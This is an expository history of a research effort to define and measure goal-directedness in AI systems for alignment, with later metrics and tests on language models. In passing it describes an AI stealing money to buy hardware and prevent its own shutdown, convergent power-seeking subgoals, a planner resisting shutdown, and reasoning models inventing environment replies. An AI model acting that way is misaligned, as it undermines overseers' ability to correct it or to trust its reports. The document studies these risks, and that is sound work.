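Wentworth, in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, later illustrated the danger with an invented story. Engineers at Bell Telephone must ensure that a signal the enemy can see contains no information about a secret message. They measure information by the square of Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient, which sensibly gives 0 for no information and 1 for perfect information. They reduce the correlation to zero, but the enemy still reads the messages. For example, if the message is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is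 its square, the correlation is exactly zero, yet a signal of 0 reveals that the message is 0. Measuring information with Claude Shannon's mutual information would have revealed the leak. Its formula follows from defining information as the number of bits saved in sending the message if the receiver already knows the signal. Wentworth asked only that whatever the arguments leave open should match what the intuition leaves open, not that every concept should have a single correct formula.

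### The link with safety

Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, commented that he saw no correlation between the numbers and safety, and asked whether Shimi took a lower number to mean a safer system. Shimi answered that he had deliberately avoided a single number because the pattern across many goals might be more informative. For example, a system with one goal that generalizes far better than all the others seemed to him more exposed to the dangers Shah had described. By safety he meant a lower chance that an AI steals money to buy hardware and prevent its own shutdown, not a lower chance of unexpected mistakes.

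Holtman was willing to call every AI system goal-directed, since people build such systems to pursue goals of their own. He thought it had proved more productive to analyze the danger Shimi had in mind by asking whether a system has an incentive to control something, how much power it has, and how far ahead it plans. Only a short planning horizon seemed to him to resemble a lack of goal-directedness. This was awkward for Shimi, who had left out far-sightedness, the criterion that measures the planning horizon.

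### Later measures

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, also starts from Dennett, though it does not cite the project. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), avoids the fault Wentworth found. Entropy is a measure of randomness.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. It moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues construct the most random policy that achieves it. Taking the most random one avoids any assumption beyond the level of success, and covering every level allows for incompetent mice that still want cheese. From this collection they pick the policy that best predicts what the mouse does, and they calculate how much better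 it predicts than a coin toss. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move. The best predictor here also goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

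MacDermott and colleagues proved that shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. If U is replaced by aU + b, where a is not zero, a policy whose average utility was u now has au + b. The same policies are therefore still the most random at their level of success, and the best prediction stays the same. Because a can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent failure is no accident either, but they note that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

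They tried MEG on CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent has to cross from one corner to another without going over a cliff. In one experiment, they raised the agent's probability of taking a random action from 0.1 to 0.9. MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to below 0.01 as a result. MEG for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, which they searched for with a neural network, fell from 26.1 to about 0.09.

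In the other experiment they widened the goal from one square to four and used optimal policies throughout. MEG for the true reward dropped from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. It dropped because many policies do well when the task is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. With the neural network's utility functions, MEG stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards them. The drop for the true reward suggests an answer to Collman's objection about bananas and chess, since a goal that is easier to satisfy tends to score lower under MEG.

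Someone still has to choose which variables the goal may concern. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the top score, for the same reason as the twitching robot. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be pointless. MEG also depends on the situations a policy actually reaches. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move may end up in different situations and get very different scores, so a high MEG does not guarantee generalization.

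Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, cite the literature review as a source of earlier definitions that they found hard to compute in realistic settings. Ngo mentored their work. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it is to arise from optimizing randomly drawn rewards than from choosing actions at random. They train a classifier to tell the two origins apart. If it assigns a policy probability p of coming from rewards, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives 4. In a stricter version, only a few states carry rewards, which keeps the goals simple and should favour policies that look far ahead.

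Xu and Rivera first tested this in 10,000 small random environments, where the best sign that a policy had been optimized was that it seldom chose to stay put. For the language model Llama 2, they relied on an analogy. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mathematics problems, giving feedback either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on one random token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could then recognize sparse feedback in copies trained on different problems, and it placed copies given feedback on ten tokens between the two groups. The kind of feedback can therefore be detected inside the model, but only the analogy connects it with the pursuit of goals.

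### Can a measure be objective?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen criticize both of these measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so even random wandering is optimal. MEG gives 0 here, on the grounds that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. The tie is awkward because a mouse can hunt for cheese that is not there, and MEG gives it the same score as a mouse that is only wandering.

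Their argument about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only later. Each added condition describes a different goal, and the same run through the maze fits many of them. Other agents add a further difficulty. If the mouse sees a rival walk away from the cheese, the rival may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the right response depends on how the rival reasons about the mouse. Models that allow for this quickly become too large to compute.

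Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside the system, on the grounds that different networks can realize the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result casts doubt on a general detector of goals, but it does not refute Xu and Rivera, who used activations instead of weights and compared copies of a single model.

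MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept that a score shows only how well a model fits a system, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The score is relative but not arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the utility function will get the same MEG. With Shimi's explainability, they would also have to agree on where to put the zero. Rajcic and Søgaard do not want to abandon measurement. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and recommend simulations in which one can watch goal-directed behaviour emerge among interacting agents.

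### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it receives. Shah is one of the authors. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

If choosing at random produces towers of 15 cm on average, a model builds towers of 17 cm, and its abilities would allow 19 cm, the model's GD is 0.5. As with MEG, adding a constant to all the results doesn't change GD.

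Everitt and colleagues tested a model's abilities separately to find out what it could do. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model may measure as often as it likes. They recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it chose blocks with the same accuracy.

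Most of the eight models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The tests date from spring 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

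Everitt and colleagues cite Shimi's group among those who equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in ability. This criticism does not fit the literature review, which required only enough success to make the goal recognizable, but it does fit the March formulas. A system that cannot reach its goal from most starting states gets a low generalization score, even if it uses all the ability it has to pursue that goal.

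*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations, whereas Shimi had put behaviour first. The behavioural part begins with standard capability tests. It then changes the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals, some of them only means to others, to see whether the agent's goal-directed behaviour carries over.

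## Why did the project change its method, and why did it stop?

Other researchers had questioned the group's method before Shimi wrote any formulas. In the comments on the literature review, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, doubted that the group should extract tests from whatever people had written about goal-directedness. He wanted to look for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. He thought it would be good news if no such definition existed, because the arguments would then be wrong.

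Kokotajlo also asked why the review had passed over what seemed to him the obvious definition. That definition starts from a model case, a system that represents some future state of the world, compares plans for bringing that state about, and follows the plan that looks most effective. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to this one. Which similarities are relevant depends on why one is asking, and Kokotajlo saw it as an advantage that the definition raises this question at the outset. Shimi thought the definition looked like Dennett's intentional stance. Kokotajlo replied that Dennett has already settled which similarity matters: whether we can predict a system well by treating it as the model case. He said this choice leaves out internal structure.

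Shimi, too, ultimately wanted to know whether the arguments hold, but he thought it extremely hard to prove that no property would make them work. People who speak of goal-directedness seem to have a cluster of similar ideas in mind, and he bet that if someone formalized that cluster and the arguments failed for it, they would probably fail in general. Kokotajlo answered that he would not be fully satisfied until someone had tried hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work. He had a point, since an argument could fail under a definition faithful to common usage and still work under a slightly different one.

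### The forward and backward approaches

The day after the review appeared, Shimi published a longer defence. He had originally planned to use two approaches. The forward approach defines goal-directedness from intuitions, then tests the definition on AI risk arguments. The backward approach starts from the arguments and works out what the concept must be for them to hold. Shimi had given up on the backward approach, and he used Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic source of the argument for convergent instrumental subgoals, to explain why.

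Omohundro argues that AI systems with very different goals will all have a drive to improve themselves. Shimi concluded that this follows only if a system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. The next drive, towards rationality, also requires a system that tries to get better at accomplishing its goal. Shimi found the same requirement behind every drive in Omohundro's paper and, as far as he knew, behind every AI risk argument that uses goal-directedness. But the forward approach was meant to define what trying to accomplish a goal is. Working backwards therefore returns us to the intuition we started with, so we might as well begin there.

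This reasoning is incomplete, because a system with a goal will improve itself only if it is also far-sighted and can foresee that changing itself will help it reach that goal. A chess program that considers only the current game has a goal in the ordinary sense but no reason to acquire more computers. The arguments therefore apply to some systems with goals but not to others, and a definition could use that distinction.

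Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct. In Ngo's view, someone who relies only on intuitions about human goals will miss important ideas, while someone who consults intuitions about superintelligent machines is already more or less working backwards. Ngo agreed that the backward approach fails if it aims to find a single fundamental property, but considered that aim bad philosophy, since nobody has a fundamental definition of a table or of democracy. Ngo preferred to treat a complex concept as a loose cluster of traits, ask which traits are useful to include and how they interact, and then do the same for each trait. For example, researchers could ask what kind of thinking leads a system to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, and then what ways of building a mind lead to that kind of thinking. Ngo hoped to use this method to find traits that make a system much more dangerous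 but only slightly more capable, and to design training that prevents them.

Shimi gave up the distinction, writing that it had "felt shakier by the day", but he still expected to find a core concept close to human goal-directedness, which one could then adapt to AI alignment. He thought this more efficient than aiming at the adapted version from the start. He modeled this approach on the work of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who formalizes notions such as causation and then adjusts them to each problem.

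Shimi made a further concession to Kokotajlo, who worried that testing definitions against philosophical intuitions might eliminate some that work perfectly well in the risk arguments. Kokotajlo suggested using intuitions to guide the search but not to rule definitions out. Shimi agreed that a definition could contradict some of the intuitions if it worked for the arguments. Shah, who put more weight than Shimi on the final test against those arguments, suspected that Kokotajlo was specifying only what the research should produce, not how to organize it. By then they differed little in principle, but Shimi still built his next major attempt, the set of formulas in March, from the review's criteria.

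### The lessons of the formulas

After Wentworth's objections to those formulas, Shimi thought harder about what deconfusion is. In June 2021 he described it as dissolving confusion by reducing an idea to others that we understand better, "with an application in mind". He counted even curiosity as an application. In his view, the application determines which version of a concept is worth having, and there is no need to look for the concept's essence. This was close to what Kokotajlo and Ngo had told him in January, and it was hard to reconcile with his own case against the backward approach.

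Shortly before he changed course on goal-directedness, Shimi wrote about the traps of formalization. He came from theoretical computer science, where mathematics gives a systematic way to check solutions, and he described turning to equations for comfort when an informal argument failed. The main trap, which he called obsessive formalization, is to rush to a formula, study it, and forget to check whether it still fits the original idea. He gave his March post as an example. Someone in this rush may also never ask what the applications require, and Shimi admitted he had written a whole post to justify not asking.

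A related mistake is to judge the result by the standards of pure mathematics. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. An elegant model that loses a crucial detail of the concept is incomplete, and extending a result to exotic spaces that never come up in the application has little point. Shimi meant this advice for people with a background like his own, but he encouraged philosophers and social scientists to build more mathematical models.

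One reader defended formalization as a check on understanding, arguing that a clear concept should take little further effort to formalize, and that someone who can't formalize it may be more confused than they think. Shimi accepted that a complete deconfusion would allow a formalization. But alignment researchers had gained a lot from ideas such as deception and convergent subgoals without fully formalizing them, and he thought only some applications need a full formalization, such as when a programmer has to build the concept into software.

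More specifically, Wentworth recommended studying one use of a concept at a time, since it is easier to see what matters in a concrete context, and then carrying the result over to the others. When Shimi summarized this as starting with one application and unifying later, Wentworth insisted that the unifying step was necessary. He did not expect a good result from fewer than three uses, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map. He said the uses should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

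### Four constraints

Shimi had argued that deconfusion should always start from applications, but also that the deconfusion of goal-directedness should not. On 8 August 2021, in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he wrote that he had been wrong about goal-directedness and thanked Wentworth for pushing him. He then took four applications and asked what each required of a definition.

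The first concerns convergent instrumental subgoals. Any system that has them must be highly goal-directed, but a highly goal-directed system need not have them. Shimi planned to look for simple conditions that each subgoal requires and see what they have in common. He also planned to list systems with and without each subgoal. He wanted to examine the alignment researcher Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking and find a condition that policies must meet for the theorems to hold.

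Goal-directedness should also replace the assumption of optimal policies. Researchers often imagine that an AI with a goal pursues it optimally, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But as Ngo had pointed out, a truly optimal policy for a real task is probably too complex for anyone to compute. Even AlphaGo was not optimal. Optimal play may depend on subtle tricks that only an exhaustive search would find, so it can look very different from competent play. Shimi worried that researchers might waste time on problems that only optimal systems have, or expect a problem to arrive with optimality when it will arrive much earlier. The claim "if a system is optimal for a goal, it will do X" should therefore become "if a system is goal-directed and competent enough, it will do X".

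The researchers still had to decide how much competence goal-directedness requires. The definition had to include both the competent systems that people actually build and an average chess player, but it also had to exclude some policies to be useful. Shimi proposed collecting examples of all three and looking for what the goal-directed ones share apart from being good at their task.

For learned optimizers, the condition is the converse of the one for subgoals, so goal-directedness must be sufficient for the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* to apply. Every learned optimizer should count as goal-directed, but so should some systems that have no explicit goal or do no internal search, because Shimi expected them to be dangerous too. He wanted to find out which parts of a learned optimizer he could relax while keeping it intuitively goal-directed, and what the arguments depend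 on. He also planned to list everything people found confusing about "inner optimization", so that the concept replacing it could avoid the same problems.

Taken together, the conditions on subgoals and learned optimizers give

convergent instrumental subgoals ⇒ high goal-directedness ⇒ the arguments about learned optimizers apply.

The first arrow fails if the definition is too narrow, and the second fails if it is too broad. This gave Shimi much more guidance than he had got from Omohundro's paper in January. However, the second arrow can hold only for systems that result from training, a restriction he did not state. If programmers wrote a planner by hand and gave it an explicit goal, it might well resist being shut down, but arguments about training that produces the wrong objective would not apply to it.

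The remaining constraint is that approval-directed systems should have low goal-directedness, or at least lower than pure maximizers. Paul Christiano proposed these systems, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of. He and Shah considered them less goal-directed because their goal is more flexible and they would not have the usual convergent subgoals. Shimi shared the intuition but could not defend it convincingly. He needed a clearer account of approval-directed systems, a list of how they differ from highly goal-directed ones, and conditions on a definition that would guarantee them a low score.

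One version of this constraint is that approval-directed systems have low goal-directedness. The first arrow then implies that they have no convergent instrumental subgoals. That is a strong claim, since a system that depends on its overseer's approval might have reason to keep the overseer in charge. The weaker version, that these systems are only less goal-directed than maximizers, doesn't imply this.

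Shimi had four applications, one more than Wentworth's minimum. They are less varied than Wentworth recommended, because convergent subgoals also help to justify the low score for approval-directed systems and to decide which policies a definition should exclude. Shimi had also not yet carried the results of one application over to another. His work was still a programme of research, and he presented it that way. He said that his earlier refusal to consider applications had led him into tangents whose relevance he could not check and had caused him to miss research directions. He concluded that "all that is left is work" and invited interested readers to get in touch.

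### How the work ended

Shimi published two more posts on the subject within five days. One restated his position on behaviour, and the other, on 13 August, reviewed *Agents and Devices*. The topic page *Goal-Directedness* lists no later post by him alone, though its entries run to April 2026.

Shimi seems never to have publicly explained why he stopped. When a commenter on the August post asked for a retrospective, he answered that he could probably write one after some rereading (*All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*). Wentworth then asked what Shimi had done right and wrong, and what his earlier self had most needed to hear. The topic page lists no retrospective.

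The group had dispersed before its method changed. Campolo recounts in a biography, the Future of Life Institute's *Michele Campolo*, that it formed at AI Safety Camp 2020, a programme in which people try out research in teams. Campolo then spent two years studying alignment and general intelligence at CEEALAR, a centre that hosts researchers, before starting a project that draws on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Campolo's list of posts, in *Michele Campolo*, shows a turn to ethics as early as April 2021, three months after the review. Later posts discuss "free agents", whose behaviour comes from something like moral reflection rather than from a measure chosen by their designer. Collman's later work is harder to trace, and the topic page has no post signed by Collman alone.

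Shimi was the one who received money to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, gave him $60,000 for a year of independent research to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). He was to work with Evan Hubinger, who gave him about an hour of informal mentorship a week. The plan included formalizing goal-directedness and doing more to summarize and organize other people's research. Adam Gleave, who wrote the assessment, had particularly liked that kind of work in the literature review. He doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a formalism that everyone accepted, but thought that attempts could reveal hidden assumptions.

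The payment is dated 2 April 2021, three weeks after the post with the formulas, so a lack of money does not explain why Shimi stopped writing about goal-directedness in August. But the grant was never only for that topic, and according to the report, he was looking for a job at an organization, which the pandemic had made difficult.

His interests were also broadening. In June 2021 he wrote that he had no research agenda of his own and worked on several problems with several researchers, clarifying their intuitions for their purposes. He had felt bad about this until he came to see deconfusion itself as his speciality. He then turned to studying how research works. His seven-post series *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* describes a two-month training in building better tools of thought for alignment research. In April 2022, a year after the grant, the London company Conjecture named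 Shimi among its early staff in its launch announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

At Conjecture, Shimi ran Refine, a three-month paid fellowship meant to produce researchers with radically new agendas. By his own count, none of the five participants in the first cohort met that target, although he saw other benefits. He explained at length why there would be no second cohort. One reason was that he wanted to concentrate on his team's epistemology work on why alignment is hard and how to tackle it. He was evidently willing to explain in public why a project had ended, so his silence about goal-directedness makes it seem more likely that the work lapsed gradually than that he decided to end it.

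Work on goal-directedness continued after he stopped in August 2021. Morgan Rogers, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund and supervised by Shimi, published five posts on it between 8 January and 18 August 2022. Rogers started from the review's criterion of explainability and hoped to find a numerical measure that would change little with small changes in the environment or in the observer's knowledge. Rogers also wanted the measure to be independent of competence, so that a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can would count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

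By March 2022 Rogers had not managed to separate the two. When a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water, we would say that it wanted the sugar. But the hypothesis that it wanted to end up in the trap predicts its behaviour better, so that hypothesis ranked higher under reasonable choices of Rogers's measures. The last two posts turned to complexity in general, including how to measure the complexity of one object when another is already given. Rogers needed this to compare explanations, because some of them transform one structure into another. In the last post, Rogers reported that the funding had run out and promised to finish the project as a hobby and combine the pieces in future posts, but the topic page lists none.

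Rogers's approach is surprising because Shimi, who supervised the project, had declared five months earlier that work should start from applications. The project instead started from an intuition about explanation and left the question of catastrophic risk for later. Rogers may have preferred this approach, or Shimi may not have insisted on starting from applications. Nobody in the original group carried out the August 2021 programme in a published series, so it is hard to say whether the new method would have worked better than the old one.

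Shimi explained the change of method himself, but we can only infer from circumstances why the project ended. The most telling are the team's dispersal, a growing interest in research method and a new job. It is less likely that Shimi had decided the concept was hopeless. In the restatement of 9 August he wrote that he kept finding more material and was quite convinced that some progress was possible, and he was still supervising work on the subject the following year.

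Shimi later came to think that agency mattered less to AI risk. Reviewing a post about how AI could cause disaster through economic competition, with no single system taking over, he praised it for showing that the problem "is not about agency". Kokotajlo disagreed and maintained that the biggest problems do involve agency. Shimi appears to have made his remark after Refine, which is too late for it to be evidence of why he stopped in 2021, but it may help explain why he did not return.
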